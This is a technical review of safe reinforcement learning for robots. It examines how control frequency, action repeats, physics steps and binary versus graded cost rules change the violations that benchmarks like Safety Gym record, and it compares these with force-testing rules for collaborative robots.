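Learned policies can use this kind of protection too. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, place a filter between the policy and the robot. The filter uses a safety index, which for one obstacle and in its simplest form is

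$$\varphi = \sigma + d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d .$$

d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, and ḋ is the rate of change of d, which is negative when the robot approaches the obstacle. Keeping φ at or below zero means keeping a clearance of at least σ plus k times the closing speed. At each step, the filter searches for an action close to the policy's action that lowers φ by a set amount by the next step, or keeps it at or below zero if it is already there. The filter doesn't need equations of motion because it can try an action in a simulator and then restore the previous state.

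A filter designed for continuous time looks only at the current rate of change of the index. The actual value after a step is

$$\varphi_{t+1} = \varphi_t + \dot\varphi_t\,\Delta + O(\Delta^2),$$

and the last term is what goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which a simulated robot drives forward at constant speed near a single fixed obstacle, for 100 steps of 0.01 s. One filter chose its actions as if they would last 0.01 s, as they did. The other assumed 0.00001 s, which is nearly continuous time, but the robot still held each action a thousand times as long. With the correct step, the index fell steadily until it was below zero. With the tiny step, it jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60.

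The toy problem uses a different index, which is positive when the straight line along the robot's heading passes too close to the obstacle. The jump therefore means that the robot was pointing in a dangerous direction, not necessarily that it collided. It still shows that a 100 Hz control loop can be too slow for a rule derived in continuous time.

For steps of realistic length, Zhao and colleagues choose the parameters of the index differently. The margin σ must exceed the largest amount by which the distance can shrink in one step. If the closing speed is at most 1.5 m/s, σ must exceed 3 cm at 50 Hz and 15 cm at 10 Hz, which are the same as the reaction distances above. The factor k must be at least the top closing speed divided by the available acceleration, and somewhat more if the filter should also bring the robot back from unsafe states. With 1.5 m/s and 3 m/s², k is at least half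 a second. At top speed, the index then requires a clearance of about 78 cm at 50 Hz and 90 cm at 10 Hz. These clearances are larger than the stopping distances calculated above because k times the speed is twice the braking distance.

The proof also assumes that at most one obstacle is close to critical at any time, where "close" means that the index could reach zero within a single step. The longer the step, the further apart the obstacles have to be. A cluttered room might satisfy the assumption at 50 Hz but not at 10 Hz.

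In eight environments built in Safety Gym, combining the filter with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the measured cost to zero. Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian version of PPO did not, even with a cost limit of zero. The filtered policy earned on average 95% of the reward of the other safe methods. The proof and the measured cost both cover only the instants at which the filter acts. The system could still violate a safety constraint undetected between those instants, though the margin in the index makes this less likely.

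### ATACOM at 100 Hz and 50 Hz

A filter corrects unsafe actions after the policy proposes them, whereas ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold") changes how the policy's actions translate into motion. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) add a slack variable to each constraint to measure how much room is left before the limit. They then convert every action into a motion that keeps the constraint value plus the slack at zero. As the slack runs out, motion towards the limit slows down, whatever the policy outputs.

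Liu and colleagues list the method's assumption of continuous time as a limitation because it requires a high control frequency. They ran a simulated planar robot at 100 Hz and an air hockey robot at 50 Hz. The planar robot never hit its fixed obstacle during training, in any setting. One setting determines how late the slowing begins, much like α in the hazard example. Starting later left the policy more freedom and improved its reward, but Liu and colleagues note that it also requires a higher control frequency.

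In the air hockey simulation, a robot arm with seven joints had to hit a puck into a goal without touching the table or exceeding its joint limits. With an accurate model of the arm, it violated at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute these violations mainly to the low control frequency and to errors in following the commanded motion. That explanation is plausible, but they did not repeat the task at a second frequency, so the experiment does not show how much of the 0.1% a higher control frequency would remove. Violations also became more frequent when the model overestimated the arm's speed limit and ATACOM commanded speeds that the arm could not reach.

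A real arm then trained for another 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and the largest violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. ATACOM can evidently work well at a moderate frequency, even though its proof assumes continuous time.

### When very small steps break learning

All of this suggests running the policy as fast as the hardware allows. For a learned policy, however, shorter steps can make training fail. One reason concerns Q-learning, a family of methods that estimate an action value Q(x, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state x and following the policy afterwards. The agent prefers the action with the highest value. The state value V(x) is the total future reward from following the policy right away. If the agent holds a for one step and arrives in state x′, then

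$$Q(x,a) = r(x,a)\,\Delta + \gamma^{\Delta}\, V(x'),$$

where r is the reward per second and γ is the discount factor per second. In a short step, the action earns little reward and moves the state only a little, so both effects shrink in proportion to Δ. It follows that Q(x, a) = V(x) + O(Δ), as Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved for smooth problems. In the limit, every action has the same value and the agent has no basis for choosing.

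Suppose braking is worth 1 unit of reward per second more than driving on. At 10 Hz, the values of the two actions differ by 0.1, and a neural network with an error of 0.01 still ranks them correctly. At 1,000 Hz, they differ by 0.001, and the same error makes the ranking nearly random. A network that estimates future cost has the same problem if cost builds up smoothly over time.

To fix this, Tallec and colleagues learn the rescaled difference (Q − V)/Δ directly, since it keeps its size as the step shrinks. In their tests, which measured reward, shorter steps made the standard method, DDPG, perform worse on two simulated walking tasks and less reliably on a pendulum. Their method stayed stable on the pendulum and two of the walkers, but was not clearly stable on a third walker. On a pole-balancing task, noise hid any difference.

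Changing the control frequency without adjusting the discount factor also changes how far ahead the agent plans. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step looks ahead about 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 Hz, 2 seconds at 50 Hz and 0.2 seconds at 500 Hz. A robot that needs half a second to brake should look further ahead than 0.2 seconds. Tallec and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the discount per second.

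Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and TRPO, don't rank actions by value. They estimate from sampled episodes how a small change in each network parameter would affect the total reward. Park, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this estimate becomes noisier as the step shrinks. Its total variance, meaning the sum of the variances of all its components, satisfies

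$$\text{total variance} \;\ge\; \frac{T\,c}{\Delta \cdot \min_k \sigma_k^2} .$$

T is the episode length in seconds, σ_k is the size of the random variation the policy adds to the k-th part of its action, and c is a lower bound on how much the total reward varies by chance when that random variation is held fixed. An episode contains T/Δ decisions, each with independent randomness. The estimator multiplies the sum of their contributions by the episode's total reward, so more decisions mean more noise. Going from 50 Hz to 500 Hz raises the bound tenfold.

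The bound applies to the plain estimator in random environments. Practical algorithms reduce the variance, but Park and colleagues expect it to keep growing as time steps get shorter if the learning rate and batch size stay the same.

Short steps also hamper exploration. If a robot picks a random velocity at every step, its moves largely cancel out, and the typical distance it travels from its starting point in a given time is proportional to √Δ, where Δ is the time step. At 500 Hz it gets about a third as far as at 50 Hz. A robot that stays near its starting point may never reach a hazard, so a low cost at a very high control frequency can mean that the policy has learned nothing. It therefore helps to read the cost together with the reward.

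Holding actions for longer counteracts these problems. *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (Hashimoto and Tsuruoka, 2021) compared action repeats of 1, 4 and 8 on four simulated tasks, using a method that also learns from the observations made during each repeat. Repeats improved the score on a car-racing task and two video games, but not on a pendulum task, where quick corrections probably matter more. Ordinary training failed completely on the pendulum with a repeat of 8.

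### Repeating an action only while it still fits

Repeating each action for a fixed number of steps again increases the distance the system travels before it can react. Methods that let the policy choose a duration along with each action have the same weakness, since the agent can't react until the chosen time is up. Park and colleagues propose Safe Action Repetition, in which the policy outputs an action and a radius. The agent repeats the action while the state stays within that radius of where it was when the repetition began. It checks this at every base step, so if a sudden push moves the state outside the radius, the agent makes a new decision almost at once.

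Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem in which an alarm goes off at a random moment and the agent must press a button soon afterwards, but never before. A policy that commits to durations must shorten them as the deadline tightens, and the variance of its gradient estimate grows without limit. A policy with a suitable region waits until the alarm changes the state, and the variance of its gradient estimate stays at 2.

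Park and colleagues then tested Safe Action Repetition on eight MuJoCo tasks, mostly walking and balancing, with time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 s (2,000 to 20 Hz). Ordinary PPO and TRPO could not maintain their performance at the shortest steps. With Safe Action Repetition they mostly did, and on some tasks the shortest step gave the best result. On a swimming task, performance fell slightly as the steps got shorter. When the researchers added random pushes or noise in the actions, Safe Action Repetition outperformed a method with preset durations on most tasks.

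Despite the method's name, Park and colleagues measured total reward and did not count safety violations. Reward and safety can overlap, since a pendulum-balancing episode ends when the pendulum falls. But a walker can earn a high reward while exceeding a joint or speed limit. The method plausibly helps with safety because it shortens the reaction time, but that needs to be tested separately.

### Varying the control frequency with fixed checks

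None of these experiments varied a robot's control frequency while counting violations at a fixed check rate. Such an experiment is easy to set up in simulation. The simulator would use a physics step of 2 milliseconds and record the robot's position at every step, while the policy would run at 10, 25, 50 or 100 Hz. Every episode would last 20 seconds, and each control frequency would use the same set of hazard layouts. The score would be the time spent inside hazards, computed from the 500 Hz recording for all four control frequencies.

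The effect of control frequency can be measured by running one trained policy at several frequencies or by training a new policy at each frequency. The first method shows how slower reactions affect that policy, but it may exaggerate the danger, because a policy trained at 50 Hz was not trained with longer delays. The second lets each policy adapt, for example by driving more slowly, but the results then include any failure to learn. To check for such a failure, one can take a policy trained at 50 Hz and run it at 500 Hz. If it stays safe and earns a good reward while a policy trained at 500 Hz does badly, the training at 500 Hz is probably at fault.

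For newly trained policies, the cost budget and the discount also have to stay fixed per second, and the learning algorithm should receive its cost from the same fine checks. The amount of training is harder to equalise, because the same simulated time contains fewer decisions at a lower frequency. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka fixed the number of environment steps, so with a repeat of 8 their agent made an eighth as many decisions. Park and colleagues plotted most of their training curves against the number of decisions. Either choice can favour one end of the frequency range, so results under both are worth reporting.

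Scoring each recording a second time, with only the readings at the control steps, then shows how much of a difference comes from the checks. Here is an invented result for two of the frequencies:

| | Policy at 50 Hz | Policy at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside hazards | 0.4 s | 0.8 s |
| Unsafe checks at 500 Hz | 200 | 400 |
| Unsafe checks, one per control step | 20 | 8 |

With one check per control step, the slower policy appears to have cut its violations by 60%, from 20 to 8. The fixed checks show that it spent twice as long in the hazards. Its count fell because it was checked only one-fifth as often per second, which more than offset the doubled unsafe time (2 × 1/5 = 8/20).

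## How cost is recorded when actions are repeated

With an action repeat of four, the code that repeats the action receives four costs per decision but must return a single value. It can return their sum, whether any of them was 1, or only the last one. This choice can change the published cost severalfold.

### The sum, any and last rules

For a repeat of k base steps with binary costs c₁ to c_k, the three rules are

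$$c^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j, \qquad c^{\text{any}} = \max_{j}\, c_j, \qquad c^{\text{last}} = c_k .$$

Take a run of 12 base steps with a repeat of four. Written in groups, one per decision, the costs are 0110 0010 1111.

| Costs during the repeat | Sum | Any | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Only the sum rule preserves the original total of seven unsafe base steps. Multiplying that total by the length of a base step, say 0.02 s, still gives the estimated unsafe time, 0.14 s. The any rule shows that each of the three repeats included at least one unsafe base step, but not how many. The last rule misses the first two excursions. With a budget of 5, the run fails under the sum rule and passes under the other two.

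The cost rate also depends on whether the cost is divided by base steps or by decisions. Seven unsafe steps out of 12 base steps give a rate of 0.58. Dividing the same seven by the three decisions gives 2.3, which can't be the fraction of steps that were unsafe because it is greater than 1. A paper that reports a rate "per step" therefore has to specify whether a step is a base step or a decision.

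When each action is repeated four times, a full episode of 1,000 base steps contains 250 decisions. Under the sum rule, a policy that exactly meets the usual budget of 25 is unsafe at 25 base steps. Under the any rule, 25 of its decisions each contain between one and four unsafe steps, so the total number of unsafe base steps is between 25 and 100. Under the last rule, the total can reach 775, because all four steps can be unsafe in 25 decisions and the first three can be unsafe in the other 225.

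That worst case is unlikely. The last rule amounts to checking every fourth base step, so with random timing it records a quarter of the unsafe steps on average. Multiplying the recorded total by four corrects for this.

No such factor exists for the any rule, because its total depends on how long the excursions last. An excursion of m base steps that starts at a random point within a repeat touches on average

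$$1 + \frac{m-1}{k}$$

repeats. The table compares two runs that each have 20 unsafe base steps, again with a repeat of four.

| | Sum | Any | Last (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One excursion of 20 steps | 20 | 5.75 on average | 5 |
| 20 excursions of one step, each in a different repeat | 20 | 20 | 5 |

Under the "any" rule, the many short excursions cost more than three times as much as the single long one. A designer might want that, for example because each new contact with a fragile object can break it, but it is a different safety requirement from the one the original budget expressed.

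In large hazards, the last rule misses only shallow intrusions. With base steps of 0.02 s, a robot driving straight at 1 m/s across the edge of a round hazard 0.4 m wide can go at most 4 mm deep without being recorded inside it. Brief collisions with objects are easier to miss.

### How the last rule arises by accident

A researcher can end up using the last rule without choosing it. *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the published code of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, includes a modified copy of Safety Gym and its documentation. According to the documentation, each step returns an observation, the reward, an end-of-episode flag, and a dictionary called "info", which contains the cost.

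Ordinary reinforcement learning has no cost, so a general-purpose action-repeat wrapper is not designed to handle the dictionary's cost entry separately. It adds up the rewards so that the agent receives everything it earned, but returns only the latest observation and dictionary. The costs recorded in the dictionaries from earlier base steps are therefore lost.

ManiSkill's *Action Repeat* describes a wrapper of this kind for a library of simulated robot tasks, which returns the sum of the rewards and the last valid dictionary. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.utils.wrappers.action_repeat* matches this description. Its loop adds each new reward to the running total and overwrites the dictionary's old entries with the new ones. This causes an error only if someone uses the wrapper with an environment that returns its cost in the dictionary.

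The error is hard to notice because the program doesn't crash, and adding up one cost per decision over the episode looks correct. When the researcher sets each action to run for four steps, the measured cost falls to about a quarter, which can look like a benefit of repeating actions. A Lagrangian method may then train a policy that spends about four times as long in hazards as intended.

One can detect this error by running a fixed list of commands twice from the same starting state, first without the wrapper, sending each command four times in a row, and then with the wrapper, sending each command once. If the simulation is deterministic, the robot moves identically in both runs, so the total costs should be equal. In the 12-step example, a wrapper with the error gives a total of 1, while the run without the wrapper gives 7. To fix the wrapper, one adds up the cost inside the loop and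 writes the total into the dictionary before returning it.

If an environment returned the cost as a fifth value, a wrapper written for four values would probably stop with an error. The researcher would then have to choose a rule for recording the cost over repeated actions.

### Episodes that end during a repeat

An episode can end in the middle of a repeat, for example when it reaches its time limit. If the 12-step run ended after ten base steps, the costs would be 0110 0010 11, and the totals would be 5, 3 and 1. The last decision would cover only two base steps, so code that calculates episode length as decisions times repeat would get 12 steps instead of 10. The discrepancy is usually small. A 1,000-step episode with a repeat of three has 334 decisions, so the code would get 1,002 steps.

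Some environments end the episode at the first violation. If the wrapper also stops repeating the action there, the unsafe step is the last one in its repeat, and all three rules record a cost of 1. The choice of rule matters only in environments such as Safety Gym, where the robot can keep going after a violation.

When a simulator runs many environments in parallel, one may finish while others still have base steps to go. ManiSkill's wrapper keeps stepping until all environments have finished or the repeat is complete, and discards whatever a finished environment returns after its end. With a repeat of three, an environment that finishes at the second base step contributes two rewards and the dictionary from that step. A wrapper that sums costs also needs to discard what comes after the end, or it will add costs that don't belong to the episode.

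When the physics simulation crashes, zifanwu's copy of the Safety Gym engine ends the episode and returns a dictionary that has a "cost_exception" entry but no "cost" entry. An example script in the same code treats a missing cost as 0, so a step that ended in a crash counts as safe. The CAL training code reads "cost" directly, so it would stop with an error. ManiSkill's method of copying entries one by one would keep the cost from the previous base step, because the new dictionary has no cost to copy. These crashes should be rare, but a policy that drives the simulator into unstable states might cause more of them.

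### Safe SLAC

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested Safe SLAC, a method that learns from camera images, on six Safety Gym tasks with an action repeat of two. The agent receives a new image only after both base steps, so this is frame skipping. Hogewind and colleagues add up both the rewards and the costs over the two steps, so their budget of 25 per episode still means 25 unsafe base steps.

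Safe SLAC's cost prediction doesn't fit this rule. The method trains a model to predict the next image, reward and cost from a compressed description of the situation. The model uses a Bernoulli distribution for the cost, which allows only the values 0 and 1. Hogewind and colleagues justify this by noting that the cost is binary in their environments. That is true of a single base step, but the sum over two steps can also be 2.

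A sum of 2 isn't a rare exception, either. A robot that spends 20 base steps in a hazard produces nine or ten 2s and at most two 1s. Hogewind and colleagues don't explain how the model handles these values. Their code might reduce each 2 to a 1 before training the model, which would then predict whether any of the two steps is unsafe. If a 2 entered the usual formula unchanged, something odd would happen. The formula scores a predicted probability p against a recorded cost c by

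$$c \ln p + (1-c)\ln(1-p).$$

For c = 1, the best possible score is 0, at p = 1. For c = 2, the expression becomes 2 ln p − ln(1 − p), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. When the recorded cost is usually 2, training would keep pushing the prediction toward 1 without converging.

The mismatch probably has little direct effect on the published cost. Safe SLAC adjusts its penalty using the actual total cost of each training episode, not the model's prediction. A second network, which estimates future cost, also learns from recorded costs. The model influences the policy indirectly, through the compressed description the policy takes as input.

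The choice of rule can affect whether a policy meets the cost limit. On DoggoGoal1, the Goal task with a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC earned far more reward than the other methods but ended slightly above the limit. Hogewind and colleagues then tripled the learning rate of the penalty, which made the policy safer but lowered its reward. Under the "any" rule, the original policy would probably have met the limit without the higher learning rate. With an action repeat of two, that rule roughly halves the recorded cost of long excursions, which is more than enough to remove a slight excess.

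### LAMBDA

Hogewind and colleagues took the action repeat of two and the yes-or-no cost model from earlier work, including LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*. LAMBDA also learns a model of the environment from images, then trains its policy largely on episodes simulated by that model. It predicts cost with a binary classifier, a network that labels situations as safe or unsafe. Unsafe situations become rare as the policy improves, so As and colleagues give them more weight in training.

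As and colleagues don't specify how they combine the two costs within a repeat. The any rule and the last rule would both work with the classifier as is, while summed costs would first have to be reduced to 0 or 1. The evaluation score is defined as the total cost over an episode of 1,000 steps, which suggests the sum rule. The code could also do both, summing costs for the score and reducing them to 0 or 1 for the classifier.

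In the published results, LAMBDA met the cost budget of 25 on all six tasks. The table lists the reported costs and what the original totals would be, on average, if the code had kept only the last cost of each repeat.

| Task | Reported cost | Unsafe base steps under the last rule |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| PointGoal2 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.1 | 46.2 |
| PointPush1 | 21.4 | 42.8 |
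| PointButton1 | 21.7 | 43.4 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 11.4 | 22.8 |

Under the last rule, LAMBDA would have exceeded the original budget on three of the six tasks. The paper probably used the sum rule, which is the more natural reading of its text, but it does not explicitly state which rule it used.

### Ten physics steps behind each cost

Even without action repeat, Safety Gym applies each command for ten physics steps. In zifanwu's copy of the engine, the step function runs all ten, updates the positions and contacts, and then calculates the cost. The base step therefore already records only the cost after the last physics step, and no wrapper can recover the costs of the first nine.

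The score of a Safety Gym episode involves all three rules. At a single instant, the engine applies the "any" rule to the obstacles by adding their costs and reducing the sum to 1 or 0. It applies the "last" rule to the ten physics steps, and users of the benchmark then apply the "sum" rule to the environment steps of an episode.

The last rule at this level is harmless for hazards. With physics steps of 2 milliseconds, the same robot could cut at most a quarter of a millimetre into the same hazard without being inside it when the cost is calculated. But the rule can miss contacts, because a robot might bounce off an obstacle in less than 20 milliseconds. For vases, the movable objects that the robot should not touch, the engine guards against this by also recording a cost while a vase is moving. If the robot taps a vase between two cost calculations, the vase may still be sliding at the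 next one. Pillars can't move, so a brief touch can go unrecorded, as can a brief press of the wrong button.

The number of physics steps also affects how long training would take on a real robot. As and colleagues estimate that LAMBDA's training corresponds to roughly 30 minutes of real time for the Point robot. They base this on a physics (integration) step of 0.002 seconds, and a million such steps last 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. But LAMBDA trained for a million environment steps, each covering ten physics steps, so the real time is 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

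The estimates for the other two robots have the same error.

| Robot | Physics step | Published estimate | Real time for a million environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.002 s | 30 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| Car | 0.004 s | 60 minutes | 11.1 hours |
| Doggo | 0.01 s | 167 minutes | 27.8 hours |

The last column assumes that the million steps are base steps, not decisions, each of which would cover two base steps. The computing time reported by As and colleagues supports this. They perform 100 training updates per episode at about half a second each, and a million steps take about 18 hours in total. A million base steps make 1,000 episodes, whose updates take about 14 hours. A million decisions would make 2,000 episodes, whose updates alone would take about 28 hours, more than the reported total.

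A caption in the paper mentions that the simulator performs a random number of simulation steps before each new observation, so As and colleagues knew there could be more than one. The engine draws this number from a binomial distribution with ten trials, but by default each trial succeeds with probability 1, so the number is always ten. The 30-minute estimate would be right only if the average were one.

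As and colleagues use their estimate to argue that computation, not data collection, is the main bottleneck. This still holds for the Point robot, with 5.6 hours of driving against about 18 hours of computing, but not for Doggo. LAMBDA trained on the Doggo task for two million steps, or almost 56 hours of walking, compared with about 36 hours of computing if the computing time doubles with the number of steps.

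### Longer physics steps in CVPO and CAL

Researchers can also speed up training by lengthening the physics step. When Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) tested their algorithm, CVPO, they increased the simulation time step and reduced the maximum number of steps per episode, so that the agent could finish its tasks in fewer steps (*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, appendix). They also built a new Goal task from the Button task, in which the robot has to press a particular button, to keep the goals and obstacles in fixed positions. All the algorithms in their comparison used the modified environments.

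The appendix doesn't give the old or new values, or mention any change to the cost. If the environment still returns one cost per step, longer steps lower the count for the same motion, much as the last rule does. A wrapper that repeats actions could still add up the costs of the base steps, but a longer physics step produces no intermediate costs to add. It also makes the physics less accurate, which can change the motion.

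CAL reuses these environments. Its documentation states that it follows the CVPO implementation to accelerate training, and that all the methods in its comparison ran on the same version. The code shows some of the details that the Liu and colleagues appendix leaves out, at least for CAL:

| | Standard Safety Gym | CAL |
|---|---|---|
| Physics steps per environment step | 10 | 10 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 400 |
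| Cost at each step | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Cost budget | 25 | 10 |
| Budget divided by steps | 0.025 | 0.025 |

CAL's training code sets the limit of 400 steps, not the engine. CAL's smaller budget is proportional to its shorter episode, because 10 unsafe steps in 400 is the same fraction as 25 in 1,000. The two budgets allow the same number of unsafe seconds only if a CAL step lasts two and a half times as long as a standard one.

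The tasks also differ. In the copy of Safety Gym that comes with CAL, the second level of the Button task has 11 hazards in fixed positions and no "gremlins" (obstacles that move in circles). The documentation that zifanwu kept from the original still describes this level as having more gremlins than the first.

At the first level, which has four gremlins, a longer physics step would have two opposing effects, which the single binary cost combines. It would make the gremlins harder to avoid, because they move at 0.3 m/s in simulated time. A gremlin moves 6 mm in a step of 0.02 s, and 12 mm in a step twice as long, before the robot can react. A longer step would also make the rule about wrong buttons more lenient. After the robot presses the correct button, it can touch the others without any cost for about ten environment steps, which last about 0.2 s with the Point robot's standard step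 and 0.4 s with a step twice as long.

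## What a yes-or-no cost keeps and loses

Most violations have a size, such as the depth of an intrusion, a speed, a force or the number of objects touched. Binarisation replaces this measurement x with a 1 if it exceeds a threshold θ and with a 0 otherwise:

$$b = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The result shows only which side of the threshold x was on. If θ is zero and x is the depth inside a hazard, 1 mm and 15 cm both become 1. On the safe side, a robot that passes 1 mm from the hazard gets the same 0 as one that stays 3 m away. If an engineer later decides that the hazards should have been 5 cm wider, they can apply the new threshold to a log of distances but not to a log of zeros and ones.

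Safety Gym makes cost binary in two places. By default, the cost for each kind of obstacle is either 1 or 0, so knocking into three vases at once gives the same cost as touching one. The environment can then cap the total across all kinds of obstacle at 1.

### Several violations in one step

At each step, Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of obstacle that has a constraint, and an aggregate cost. The aggregate is either the sum of the separate costs or the single binary cost that Ray and colleagues used.

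Suppose a robot spends 15 steps of an episode inside hazards and touches vases during 12 steps. If these never coincide, the folded cost is 27, which is over the usual budget of 25. If every contact with a vase happens inside a hazard, the folded cost is 15. In general, with N_i unsafe steps for obstacle kind i,

$$\max_i N_i \;\le\; N_{\text{folded}} \;\le\; \sum_i N_i .$$

The sum is 27 in both cases. Folding the separate costs into one yes-or-no cost could also affect what a policy learns. Inside a hazard the cost is already 1, so hitting a vase there adds no cost that would teach the policy to avoid it. A researcher can prevent this by giving each kind of obstacle its own budget. The constrained formulation allows this, and Safety Gym already returns the separate costs.

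Adding the costs up instead requires deciding how bad the violations are relative to each other. A plain sum treats a step inside a hazard and a step in contact with a vase as equally bad. Graded costs make the decision harder, because someone has to choose how many centimetres of intrusion are as bad as one newton of force on a vase. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* restricts costs to indicators of whether an event has occurred, because these are easier to specify.

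Binary costs seem preferable when nobody can defend a set of severity weights. They are also easy to audit, since a person can watch a recording and confirm each 1. Their average is the frequency of violations, so a designer can state the limit as a frequency. And a simulator glitch that produces a force of a million newtons for one step adds only 1 to the total, whereas it would dominate a sum of graded costs.

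### Averaging before or after the threshold

Software often combines several readings into one, for example to keep a log small. Whether it does this before or after applying the threshold can determine whether a violation appears. If one of ten force readings exceeds a limit of 280 N but their average does not, the violation appears only if the software checks each reading before averaging.

| Readings | Threshold each, then add | Average, then threshold | Add, then threshold |
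|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 20 N, one of 300 N | 1 | 0 (average 48 N) | 1 (sum 480 N) |
| Ten of 40 N | 0 | 0 (average 40 N) | 1 (sum 400 N) |

In the first row, averaging hides a brief peak that exceeded the limit. Averaging readings before checking them against the limit can miss violations but can't create false ones, because an average is never larger than the largest reading. Adding the readings first can create false violations, as the second row shows, and does so more often as the number of readings grows.

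For hazards, the order of averaging and thresholding matters less. If the graded cost is the depth of intrusion and is zero outside the hazard, the average of several costs is positive exactly when at least one of them is. Averaging and then applying a threshold of zero therefore gives the same answer as the "any" rule for repeated actions, though the number of unsafe readings is lost. This works only because the cost is never negative. If the software averages signed depths of −3, −3, +2 and −3 cm, it gets −1.75 cm and misses the violation.

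### Graded costs as integrals

A graded cost keeps the severity, but its plain sum depends on the check rate just as a count does. To approximate the total over continuous time, each cost g_t has to be multiplied by the step length Δ:

$$\sum_t g_t\,\Delta \;\approx\; \int g(t)\,dt .$$

The robot in the earlier example drives at 1 m/s through the centre of a hazard 0.4 m wide. Its depth inside the hazard rises from zero to 20 cm and falls back to zero within 0.4 s. The depths at each time step add up to about 2 m at 50 Hz and 0.4 m at 10 Hz. Multiplying either sum by the length of the time step gives 0.04 metre-seconds.

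The graded total mixes depth with duration. A robot that stands 1 cm inside the hazard for 4 s accumulates 0.04 metre-seconds, the same as one that averages 10 cm inside for 0.4 s. A binary cost separates the two cases because it registers 4 s for the first and 0.4 s for the second. Dividing the graded total by the unsafe time gives the average depth, so it makes sense to report both the total and the time.

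The two kinds of cost are in fact closely related. Let T(θ) be the time the robot spends deeper than θ, which is what a binary cost with threshold θ measures. Then

$$\int g(t)\,dt = \int_0^\infty T(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

For the straight crossing, depth thresholds of 0, 5, 10 and 15 cm give 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 s of violation, respectively. A designer who prefers binary costs can therefore recover most of the information about severity by recording a few binary costs, each with a different depth threshold.

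Some graded costs should not be multiplied by Δ. If each step's cost is how much closer the robot has moved to an obstacle since the last step, the costs already add up to the total distance approached, whatever the step length. A maximum cost doesn't need to be multiplied by Δ either, but it can be too low if the peak falls between checks.

### Peak force in robot safety tests

Suppose a robot arm knocks against a hand, and the force follows half a sine wave over 10 milliseconds, peaking at 300 N. If the limit is 280 N, the force exceeds it for only 2.3 milliseconds. At 50 readings per second, the rate at which Safety Gym returns costs for the Point robot, there is a 12% chance that any reading exceeds the limit. At 1,000 readings per second, two or three readings exceed it, and the highest is at least 296 N.

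Collaborative robots work next to people without a fence, so industry has rules for this measurement. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force and pressure these robots may exert on each region of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German accident insurers, lists the limits and explains how to test them. A robot may clamp a hand with at most 140 N, while a free impact may reach 280 N. The limit for the face is 65 N, even for brief impacts.

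According to DGUV, even very fast contacts normally contain frequencies only up to 100 Hz. It asks for at least 1,000 readings per second and a Butterworth low-pass filter, which lets slow changes in the signal through and weakens fast ones. With the specified cut-off at 100 Hz and slope of 24 decibels per octave, the filter multiplies an oscillation of frequency f by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (f/100\ \text{Hz})^8}} .$$

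The filter keeps more than 99% of the amplitude of an oscillation at 50 Hz, 71% at 100 Hz, and 6% at 200 Hz. Filtering is a kind of weighted averaging, so these tests average the signal before they apply the threshold, and very short peaks shrink. But the rules specify the filter, so in principle every laboratory shrinks a given peak by the same amount.

COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a protocol from an EU project, has the tester filter the force signal and then take two maxima, one from the first half second of contact and one from the time after it, because brief and lasting contact have separate limits. The tester should run each test three times, and the robot fails if the highest force or pressure exceeds its limit. The result is a yes or no, but the tester applies the threshold last and records the maxima on the report form, so anyone can apply a different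 limit later.

The pressure foil in this protocol records the highest pressure but not when it occurred, so COVR uses the same value for both the impact and clamping phases. DGUV's limits for the palm of the dominant hand are 260 N/cm² when clamped and 520 N/cm² in a brief impact. A brief peak of 300 N/cm² would be acceptable, but the robot fails because the foil can't show that the peak was brief. A binary cost log, by contrast, records when a violation occurred but not how large it was.

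Even with a fixed filter, readings vary between instruments. Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022), in *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices*, note that ISO/TS 15066 gives no precise information on the measurement setup. They compared three commercial devices, which differed by 5% on average in the peak force they measured. A 5% difference is enough to raise a reading of 275 N above a limit of 280 N.

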